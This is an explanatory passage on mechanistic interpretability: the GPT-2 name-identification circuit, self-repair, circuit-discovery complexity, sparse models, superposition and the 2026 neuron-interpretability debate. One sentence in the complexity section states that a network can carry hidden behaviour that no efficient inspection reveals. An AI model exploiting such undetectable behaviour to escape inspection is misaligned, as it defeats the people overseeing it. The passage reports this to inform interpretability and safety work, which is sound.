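Unlike the name movers, two more heads lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues guessed that this hedges the model's predictions, since training heavily penalises confident mistakes. The last eight heads do little unless the name movers fail.

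### How swapping activations revealed the circuit

Wang and colleagues found these heads with a method they called path patching. They paired each test sentence with a version containing three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to", which has the same grammar but no right answer. They ran the model on both sentences and recorded every head's output. Then they ran the first sentence again, replaced one head's output with its output from the second sentence, and let the change travel along only one path, for example straight to the final scores. If Mary's lead shrank a lot, that path mattered.

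The researchers began at the output and worked backwards. Only a few of the 144 heads, all near the end of the model, had a large direct effect on the scores. These were the name movers and their two opposites. The researchers then looked for heads that affected where the name movers attended, and found the four steering heads. Next, they looked for heads that affected those four.

Path patching shows that a head matters but not what it does, so the researchers also tested each group's supposed function. If the name movers copy names, they should copy any name. The researchers calculated what each name mover would output if it attended entirely to a given name, and that name was among the top five results more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

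The steering heads could be passing on either the name to avoid ("John") or its place in the sentence. Wang and colleagues separated the two by swapping in these heads' outputs from altered sentences, some with different names and some with the two names in the opposite order. Mary's lead came out at roughly

lead ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

where each signal counts as 1 if it is correct and −1 if it points to the wrong person, and the name signal counts as 0 if it refers to somebody unrelated. With both signals correct, the formula gives 3.30, and the measured lead was 3.55. With the position reversed and the name correct, it gives −1.32, and the model did prefer "John", by 0.99. So these heads mainly pass on a location, like a librarian who gives a shelf number rather than a title.

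Finally, the researchers switched off every head outside the circuit by fixing its output at an average value. Mary's lead fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit reproduced 87% of it. They did not switch off any neurons in this test. The model could not do the task when every layer of neurons after the first was switched off, and Wang and colleagues did not work out what those neurons contribute.

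The researchers also used the circuit to predict how to fool the model. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When they put an extra sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and the gift, the model preferred "John" in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. Wang and colleagues admitted, however, that somebody could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

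### Heads that take over

Wang and colleagues found the eight remaining heads when they switched off all three name movers. Mary's lead fell by only 5%, although the change should have ruined the model's performance. Other heads had begun to copy her name to the output. The researchers called these backup name movers. Only four of them behave much like ordinary name movers, and two others normally copy both names equally.

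They suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. That would explain why backups exist, but not how they take over. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found part of the mechanism in the two heads that oppose the name movers. These heads push a name's score down in response to the name movers pushing it up. When the name movers are off, the two heads push down less, and the score partly recovers. This accounted for 39% of the recovery, and it doesn't require any part of the network to detect the damage.

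Researchers now call the effect self-repair, and it also occurs in other models and with words other than names. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it for each head of the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. If a head adds 1 to the score of the right word, but removing the head lowers the score by only 0.7, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, as did heads in models of other sizes and families, but the repair was usually incomplete and varied from one text to another.

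Self-repair makes ablation harder to trust, because an important head can look useless when researchers remove it, as the neuron did in the small network that played Space Invaders. Path patching partly avoids this problem by measuring a head's direct effect before later parts of the network can compensate.

### How well has the circuit held up?

Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit was complete by removing the same heads from it and from the whole model. A complete circuit should still behave like the model, but if the circuit is missing a spare part that the model has, the model will perform better after the removal. The two matched when the researchers removed random heads or a whole group at once. But when a program searched for the heads whose removal would make the two differ most, it found sets that produced a difference of up to 3.09, nearly as large as Mary's original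 lead. Those sets mixed heads from several groups, and nobody could say what they had in common.

A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backups or the two opposing heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's lead, closer than the 26-head circuit did. But it failed the easier completeness tests, which the larger circuit passed. So the percentage of behaviour that a circuit reproduces is a poor guide to whether anything is missing from it.

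In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda described the circuit as "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model". Later researchers have mostly built on it rather than overturned it, and the task is still a standard benchmark. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used the task to study the sentences that GPT-2 small gets wrong, and reported an accuracy of 79.7%. That is well below 99.3%, probably because the higher figure counts only whether the model ranks "Mary" above "John", and it can rank some other word above both. The circuit explains how the model chooses between two names, but it explains much less about why the model produces a name at all.

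The circuit is now so well known that an AI system that appears to discover it may just be repeating what was in its training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows GPT-5 describing the circuit in detail, including the name movers and the heads that steer them, though GPT-5 wrongly credited the work to Anthropic.

### Multiple choice in a model 600 times larger

A year later, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried the same kind of analysis on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and 5,120 attention heads. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. It looked only at how the model finds the letter next to the right answer, not at how it determines which answer is right. Smaller versions of Chinchilla could not find the letter. The 7-billion-parameter version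 scored 26% when it had to give the letter, about the same as guessing, while the full model scored 68%.

The methods worked at this scale. Lieberum and colleagues identified 45 components (32 heads and 13 layers of neurons) that accounted for 80% of the direct push towards the right letter. When they copied these components' activations from one question into the model's processing of a question with a different answer, the model mostly gave the first question's letter.

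The most interesting were the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the question to the right letter and copy it. A head compares a list of numbers at the current position, called the query, with a list at each earlier position, called the key, and attends most to the positions where the two match best. In Chinchilla, these lists have 128 numbers. Lieberum and colleagues found that they could reduce the part that distinguishes the letters to three numbers without harming performance. In those three dimensions, the keys for A, B, C and D sit at the corners of a tetrahedron. The natural guess was that each key stands for a place in the list, such as "first item" or "second item".

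The heads seem to use partly the position in the list and partly the particular letters A to D. When the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters such as O, E, B and P, the three-number version recovered only between a third and a half of the performance. Changing the punctuation between the answers or removing the introduction made no real difference. With the labels 1 to 4, the correct letter heads hardly contributed, but Chinchilla itself did badly on those questions, so that result is better evidence about the model than about the explanation.

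Hendrycks and Hiscott, in AI Frontiers, cited this months-long study as evidence against mechanistic interpretability. Lieberum and colleagues themselves called the manual work very labour-intensive and some of their results noisy and contradictory. For instance, the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller overall effects, and the team had no satisfying explanation. Self-repair may partly explain the difference. The team described only the last stage of one skill, and most of the circuit that feeds into it was still unknown.

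They also tried to describe what the correct letter heads do in a few lines of computer code. The code was easy to follow, but its terms, such as "item number", were only roughly accurate. The researchers expected the differences to matter in odd cases, such as a question with the labels 1, 2, C and D. Anyone who needed to know what the heads would do in those cases would probably have to go back to the original arithmetic, which makes this a measured example of the problem of lost exceptions.

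### Why there may be no quick way to find the smallest circuit

Both teams worked backwards from the output and kept the components whose effects seemed large enough. Neither could rule out a smaller circuit. To rule one out in GPT-2 small, somebody would have to test every possible set of heads. Each of the 144 heads can be in the set or out of it, so there are 2¹⁴⁴ sets, about 2 × 10⁴³. A computer that tested a billion sets a second would need about 7 × 10²⁶ years. For Chinchilla's heads, the number of sets has more than 1,500 digits.

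Finding a circuit is hard partly because an attention head's value depends on which other heads are in the circuit. A backup name mover, for example, adds little when the name movers are on and a good deal when they are off. The number of possible circuits alone wouldn't necessarily make the search hard. A list of 144 positive and negative numbers has just as many subsets, but anyone can find the one with the largest total by picking out the positive numbers, because each number adds the same amount whatever else is in the subset.

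Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether any method could always avoid the search. They studied networks made only of layers of neurons, which are simpler than transformers. Even in these networks, finding the smallest circuit that gives the same output as the full network on a single input is NP-hard. A fast method that worked for every network would also solve thousands of other hard problems in scheduling, routing and logic, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Many related tasks are hard too, and settling for a circuit close to the smallest does not generally help. If the circuit has to work on all inputs, checking a candidate is also difficult, because it could fail on an untested input.

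Some less ambitious tasks are easy. Adolfi and colleagues proved that there is a fast way to find a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which does the job and contains at least one part it cannot do without. If a researcher removes GPT-2's heads one at a time in a fixed order, the model goes from getting a sentence right to getting it wrong, so at some point removing a single head must change the answer. Instead of testing every step, the researcher can remove half the heads, check the answer, and repeat the search in whichever half of the sequence contains a change. About eight tests are enough for 144 heads. The resulting circuit contains one head that is certainly essential to it, but may also contain dozens that do nothing.

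This obstacle differs from computational irreducibility because the network's output is already known, and the difficulty is finding the parts responsible. The proofs show only that any method will be slow on some networks, which may be contrived ones that encode a difficult puzzle. Training may produce networks with regularities that make the search easier, just as most real delivery routes are easier to plan than the worst imaginable ones. Wang and colleagues did find a useful circuit without testing 10⁴³ sets. But nobody has identified a regularity that all trained networks share and proved that it makes their smallest circuits easy to find.

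In practice, researchers use faster methods that aren't guaranteed to find the smallest circuit. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes one, CircuitLasso, which estimates which components are connected. The computation it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of places it examines in the model. If that number doubles, the computation roughly quadruples, whereas the number of possible circuits is squared. There may not be a single smallest circuit anyway, as with the tiny networks that had thousands of interpretations.

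The worst case matters more if somebody may have tampered with the network. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that a network can contain hidden behaviour that no efficient inspection will reveal, even if the inspector can read every weight.

### Training networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried training less tangled networks instead of looking for better ways to search tangled ones. In an ordinary transformer, a neuron can read from and write to every number in the list that the model keeps for each token, so training can spread one concept over many numbers and neurons. The researchers made that difficult by forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They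 gradually reduced how many they kept, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 was left.

They trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a program. For each task, they trained on–off switches for the model's parts to find the smallest circuit that still did well. On average, these circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in an ordinary, or dense, model equally good at predicting code.

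One task was to end quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that began it, single or double. The circuit for this task has nine connections. In the first layer, one neuron responds to either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model produces. The model's performance was preserved when everything except this circuit was removed, and ruined when only the circuit was removed.

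A second circuit shows how an explanation can predict a model's mistakes. In Python, a list begins and ends with square brackets, and a list inside another list needs two closing brackets. One attention head estimates how deeply nested a list is by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. A second head then checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Suppose the cut-off is 0.15. After ten tokens, two open brackets give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. But if the inner list continues until there are 40 tokens in total, the average falls to 0.05, and the model should mistake the nested list for a simple one.

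When Gao and colleagues tested long lists, the model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The researchers could also cause the reverse mistake by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before a simple list. They found the weakness with long lists by understanding the circuit, and it is less obvious than GPT-2 small's weakness with repeated names. Each of the three circuits they studied closely took one researcher about a day.

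Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. If the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero simplifies the circuits but makes the model worse at predicting code. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights gives both simpler circuits and better predictions. But the researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability, and they do not expect sparse models ever to match the best dense ones. They hope to build understandable models about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020, and use them to learn what to look for in other models.

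They also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with translators that convert one model's activations into the other's at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for "double quotation mark" to "single" and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on a second task had a weaker effect. Both models were small, and Gao and colleagues called the results preliminary.

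### What researchers have found since

Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work with models trained on simple stories. He mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits, but found that the search for the smallest circuit can produce one that the model doesn't use. In one test, he invented a nonsense task where a man's name should lead to the word "is" and a woman's to "when". The search still found a circuit of about 30 parts that got more than 95% right, even though the model had never learned this rule. Switching off enough other parts had in effect made the remaining ones perform a new task.

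Another test used a simplified version of the name task, in which the correct word after "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" is "him", for Leo. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman. A circuit can get all of these right by using the first name, or by using the second and giving the opposite pronoun. The two methods give different answers when both people are the same gender. The full model still got 81% of those sentences right, so it must mostly have been using the first name, but many of the circuits that the search found got nearly all of them wrong.

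Drori blames the search rather than sparse training itself. He also switched parts off by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used average values, and he thinks averages might have given more faithful but larger circuits. A commenter on his post explained that a search can go wrong when it is allowed to switch off many parts at once, because it can choose parts whose effects cancel out and leave the right answer. The commenter suggested testing circuits by switching off the other parts in random combinations, or in combinations chosen to disrupt the model's answer as much as possible.

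Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without choosing a task. They removed one weight at a time, noted where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. For example, one weight in a story-writing model mattered around words such as "called" and "shouted". To test a rule on new text, they kept the weight active only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not. If the rule is right, the first should preserve most of the weight's effect and the second should preserve little.

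By their strictest measure, 15% of the non-zero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6% in Drori's had a reliable rule. The figure was 1.5% for a dense model of the same design as Drori's, and 0.4% for Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the non-zero weights still have no short description that meets this standard, and even a reliable rule only describes when a weight matters, without explaining what it does in those cases.

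Other researchers have gone back to dense models, the kind people use. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) rewrites an existing model's weights as products of sparser ones, to try to get the benefit of sparse weights without training a new model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that ordinary neurons can describe a dense model's circuits about as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features can. They also built a system that traces circuits directly from neuron to neuron.

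## The neuron that responded to cats and cars

Arora and colleagues went back to studying ordinary neurons, which much of the field had moved away from because of neurons like number 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1. *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, described this neuron as responding to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs" (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*). Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things, and this one became the textbook example.

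Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read. If a neuron in the next layer has a large positive weight from 4e:55, the weight alone doesn't show whether it uses 4e:55 as evidence of a cat, a car or either one. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes polysemantic neurons as a roadblock for the original attempt to reverse-engineer the network. Language models also have them. In a small one that Anthropic studied in 2023, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

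### How two neurons could hold five features

By 2022 the leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against treating superposition and polysemanticity as synonyms. Researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is one possible reason for it.

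A layer with only two neurons, A and B, might have to represent five features: dog, apple, heart, bicycle and snow. Training could place the features 72° apart around a circle, with the activations of A and B as coordinates. A dog would set A to 1 and B to 0, and an apple would set A to 0.31 and B to 0.95. A later neuron could detect a feature by multiplying each activation by the feature's matching coordinate, adding the two results and firing if the total is above 0.5.

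| Feature | A | B | Total when only a dog is present | Total when a dog and a heart are present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Apple | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Heart | −0.81 | 0.59 | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| Bicycle | −0.81 | −0.59 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| Snow | 0.31 | −0.95 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

When only a dog is present, only the dog total is above 0.5, so the later neurons get the right answer. When a dog and a heart are present, the activations add up to 0.19 and 0.59, and the only total above 0.5 is the one for apple, which isn't there. Five of the ten possible pairs fail like this. The later neurons get the other five right, because the two things in each of those pairs are neighbours on the circle.

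These failures matter little if the features are rare. If each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only about 0.1% of inputs. If each were present in half of inputs, two or more would occur together in 81% of them, and the scheme would be useless. Real layers have thousands of neurons, which leaves room for many directions that barely interfere with each other.

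Someone who looked only at neuron B would see it respond to apples and hearts, and might look for a connection between them. There isn't one, because the scheme would work just as well if heart and snow swapped places. On this view, cats and cars might share 4e:55 simply because the network had to represent both somewhere and they rarely interfere with each other.

### Separating the features

If networks do store features like this, researchers have to separate them before they can study anything else. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that turns the first one's activations into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. It then reconstructs the original activations, as closely as it can, from the few nonzero entries. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many entries.

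In the two-neuron example, the autoencoder could rebuild the activations for an apple from 1.62 units of dog and 1.62 of heart, but one unit of apple does the same with a single feature. After enough examples, it should settle on the five features without being told what they are. However, it cannot distinguish between inputs that produce the same activations. A dog and a heart together produce exactly the same activations as 0.62 units of apple, so the autoencoder would favor the incorrect apple reading because it uses fewer features.

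In 2024 Anthropic trained autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models at the time. The largest dictionary had about 34 million features. One of them responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to say that it was the bridge. Other features responded to bugs in computer code, flattery and deception. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reported that autoencoders could also split some of that network's polysemantic neurons into features with fewer meanings.

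The dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet was incomplete. The model could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. A larger dictionary might have included the rest, but nobody knows how large it would need to be, and training autoencoders takes a lot of computation. Google DeepMind's public set of autoencoders for its Gemma models took more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3.

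### What went wrong with autoencoders

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, reported testing autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests from a model's activations. One classifier used the raw activations and worked much like the perceptron in the cheese-festival example. It was nearly perfect, even on kinds of requests it had not seen in training. Classifiers that could use only a few of an autoencoder's features were clearly worse on those unfamiliar requests. The team had hoped for the opposite. If the autoencoder had learned a clean feature for harmful intent, a classifier based on it should have ignored the accidental details of the training examples and coped better with unfamiliar requests. The team made autoencoders a lower priority.

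Staff at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, ran into the same problem. *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a set of notes on a podcast with two of them, mentions that classifiers on raw activations sometimes detect harmful intent, personal data and invented facts better than autoencoder features do.

Another group trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, and the usual scores were often about as good as for trained models. These scores measure how well the autoencoder rebuilds the activations and how well a short description predicts when each feature is active. The group suggests that text may consist of many features that rarely occur together, and that a random network mostly preserves this structure. Even with random weights, the word "violin" produces a different pattern of activations from other words, so an autoencoder can find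 a "violin" feature. Some features of trained models clearly came from learning, but the scores could not be used to identify them.

Neither result disproves superposition, since networks might store features this way even if autoencoders fail to recover them. But researchers had adopted autoencoders because they thought neurons were unreadable, and by 2026 some were testing that assumption.

### A V shape

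Cammarata, who had moved to Goodfire, published the boldest answer on 15 October 2026. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that he and others misread the evidence for superposition, including their own. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes on his blog, thezvi, Cammarata describes going back to the grid of cat and car pictures, which he had seen hundreds of times, and asking for the first time what one thing they might have in common. He saw within seconds that the neuron detects a V shape.

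A cat's face narrows to a V at the chin, and the front of a car has a similar outline when photographed at an angle. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times adds that it responds to a fox's face but not to a dobermann's. The pool table and the train are the best evidence that the neuron responds to the V, since nobody would have predicted them from "cats and cars". HeadTopics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that 4e:55 still detects cats and cars, and that the V is what they share. So he now disputes only whether the combination is arbitrary.

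A commenter on the Alignment Forum post draws an analogy to an observer who studies an entropy detector without ever having heard of entropy. The observer might notice that the reading rises when a gas gets warmer and also when two separate gases mix. They would probably decide that the detector was polysemantic, when it actually measures one quantity that they have no word for.

*Zoom In* gave a second piece of evidence: a car feature that seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons in the next layer. Olah and Cammarata thought the network was storing the car feature there so later neurons could read it back. Cammarata now says no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit like it.

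Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, in which the original team could make sense of almost none of the last layer's neurons. He kept the same training pictures and network size but updated the design with improvements that engineers have since adopted for other reasons. He could then interpret 99–100% of the neurons in that layer. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broad categories, such as all cars, while those in larger versions covered particular kinds of car. If lack of space forced unrelated features together, the smallest versions should have had the strangest mixtures. This is a more direct test of superposition than looking again at old pictures, although Cammarata himself judged which neurons made sense.

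He thinks most of the remaining mixtures arise because neurons that respond to one pattern extend to related ones during training, which he calls recursive generalization. One language-model neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A neuron in another model responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali and to apparently random characters in web addresses. When Cammarata decoded the characters, they were words containing "pr", and a translation of the Bengali also suggested a link to "pr".

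Branching would make neurons easier to explain than superposition does, because each meaning has a reason for being there. It would help less with predicting what a neuron responds to. Somebody who knew only that a neuron first responded to "iy" would not guess that it now responds to "do it yourself", and an inspector who wants to rule something out needs to know about every branch.

### From 1.7% to 90%

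Two of Cammarata's figures, 1.7% from 2023 and about 90% from 2026, come from different models and measure different things, though news reports often contrasted them.

The 1.7% comes from a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI. GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron in GPT-2 XL, and the project then tested how well a model could predict the neuron's activations from the description alone. By the most generous measure, about 5,200 of the 307,200 neurons passed. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata has since returned to GPT-2 XL with newer AI tools, and estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. A sample of that size is accurate to within about four percentage points, so the main uncertainty is what he counts as one meaning.

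The 90% figure is for poles rather than neurons in Qwen3-32B, a much newer model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In this kind of model, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two ends of this range are its poles. Each neuron has a fixed list of numbers, which it adds to the model's list for the current token when its activation is positive and subtracts when it is negative. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

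| Year | Model | What had to be true | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | An automatic description predicts the neuron's activations well enough | 1.7% of neurons |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | The neuron has one main meaning | About 70% of a sample of 500 |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | The pole has one main job | About 90% of poles |

Counting poles separately also makes a model look easier to understand. A neuron that responds to one subject at its positive end and an unrelated one at its negative end counts as two poles with one subject each, rather than one neuron with two. Mowshowitz, on thezvi, likewise warns that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison.

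Cammarata explains in a footnote that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations the audit includes. One neuron, for example, responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. His tools also sometimes made a neuron appear to have an unrelated job when it didn't. The Titanic neuron often became active just before the word "boat", but the tools covered only earlier words, so the connection didn't show up. He says he included a single score mainly because early readers felt lost without one.

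### The replies

Some of the first reactions were ecstatic. Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI, wrote that this might be "one of the most important single days in deep learning history". He was more careful in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, where he acknowledged that Cammarata might be right about the finding but wrong about its meaning.

Many specialists were less impressed. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Nanda found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought the essay defined a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. This is a fair criticism of the percentages, because almost any two things have something in common, and a person determined to find one meaning will usually succeed. There is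 a reason the same neuron responds to "do it yourself" and "iy", but few people would call them one concept.

Cammarata answers that the exact number of meanings isn't important. He would treat a neuron with two or three as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, and he cares more about why they are grouped. That is reasonable if the aim is to show that networks are not arbitrary. But a safety inspector who has to decide what an active neuron means would still need to know all its meanings.

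According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), Stanford researcher Christopher Potts told MIT Technology Review that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Potts had also criticised the older method, sparse autoencoders, for years. Cammarata himself calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audit of Qwen3-32B preliminary.

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field, *Media Monitor* reports. His figure can be true even if most neurons have a clear meaning, because a list of what neurons respond to does not explain how they work together. A full explanation has to show how neurons form circuits, and a model with a million neurons has about 500 billion pairs of neurons. The V-shape neuron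 cannot tell a cat from a car on its own, so later neurons presumably have to combine its output with that of others, such as neurons that respond to fur or headlights.

*Media Monitor* reports that Cammarata agrees that some people have taken his claims too far, and accepts that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter. But he expects the work to get easier as it goes on, because each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing. He suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than picking out the parts that matter for safety. Deception, for example, may consist of many smaller pieces that nobody would recognise without knowing the neurons around them.

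Neurons are also only one part of a transformer. The circuit that picks "Mary" in GPT-2 small consists of attention heads, which the essay's percentages don't cover. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, says he thinks the layers of neurons are already fairly tractable, but he expects researchers to need other tools for attention and for the lists of numbers that the model keeps for each token.

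### Tests on newer models

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, appeared on 10 November. It first tested how much weak activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another Alibaba model. Each time the model ran, the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in its expert layers, which are groups of neurons that the model uses selectively. The model's error at predicting text rose by only 2.9%. This partly justifies Cammarata's focus on strong activations, although a small average increase could hide a large one in a few unusual cases.

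They then looked at what each neuron does, as well as what activates it. For each strong activation, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later ones used it, then grouped the activations that worked the same way. Most neurons had only one group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron, for instance, is mainly about Colorado but occasionally about tornadoes. The paper is more cautious than the essay and acknowledges that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic".

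In the most useful tests, AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and a second model used it to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The second model was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random passages, which are easier to reject than near misses. This accuracy is less useful for searching a large body of text. If a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000 and the model is 95% accurate both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't, it will raise about 50 false alarms for every correct detection.

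In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values that a model had guessed for each token from the neuron's description. The guesses repaired 73% of the damage that this method could repair. They also used the descriptions to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A vague label that happened to fit the examples would probably fail these tests, so the results answer part of Potts's criticism and part of Nanda's.

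Goodfire has a commercial interest in the outcome, because businesses are more likely to pay for its tools if they believe that models can be understood. *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) announced funding for research and for Ember, the company's product for inspecting and adjusting models, and IBTimes UK reports that investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February 2026. But the essay departs from the company's earlier message. In Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, presented sparse autoencoders as a breakthrough in resolving superposition, and Cammarata now says that there was little to resolve.

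Some of the support comes from outside Goodfire. Arora and colleagues published their results on neurons months before the essay. Shone and Dunlap, who wrote *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), worked at Anthropic, which has invested in Goodfire but also did much to make autoencoders popular. They studied what a neuron contributes to the model's output instead of what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for a question about a password-cracking program and for another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. An automatic description of what activates the neuron did not mention the name. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This does not show that each neuron has one meaning,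 since a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also repeated the kind of test that autoencoders had failed. They chose neurons by their descriptions and effects and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons needed no labelled examples and generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages. Classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better than the neurons.

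## Tracing single answers through Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers can also start from a single answer and work out how the model arrived at it. In March 2025, a team at Anthropic published two papers on a method for doing this, which they call circuit tracing. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

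One of the simplest examples is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". A person would probably think of Texas first, and then of its capital. Claude might do the same, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data. We can't tell which from the output alone.

### Building a substitute model

The researchers began by training a second network to stand in for the model's neurons, which they considered too polysemantic to read directly (a view Cammarata has since disputed). This network, a cross-layer transcoder, is related to the sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the output of a layer of neurons from the layer's input, so it can replace a step of the calculation. Each of its features reads from one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. As with an autoencoder,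 training penalises using many features at once. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which only about a hundred were typically active at any one token.

The substitute only roughly reproduces the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the neurons of a small 18-layer model with a substitute, the most likely next token stayed the same only 50% of the time. They had left out the easiest cases, where the original was more than 80% confident, so the figure would be higher on ordinary text. Still, errors in early layers build up in later ones.

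To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore correct the substitute. They add an error term equal to the difference between the real neurons' output and the features' output. If the neurons add 10 to one of the model's numbers and the features add only 8, the error term is 2. The researchers also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each head takes from each position, instead of letting the substitute calculate its own.

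After these corrections, the substitute gives exactly the same output as Claude on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the explanation is right, because the error terms would make up the difference even if the features were useless. The error terms do show how much the features have missed, although nobody can interpret them or trace them back to a cause.

### From features to a graph

With the attention patterns fixed, the effect of one feature on a later one is a simple multiplication:

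contribution = activation of the earlier feature × weight between the two

The later feature adds up the contributions it receives and becomes active if the total is high enough, much like the perceptron in the cheese-festival example. The researchers can therefore calculate how much each earlier feature, word of the prompt and error term contributed to it. They work backwards from the answer to produce what they call an attribution graph.

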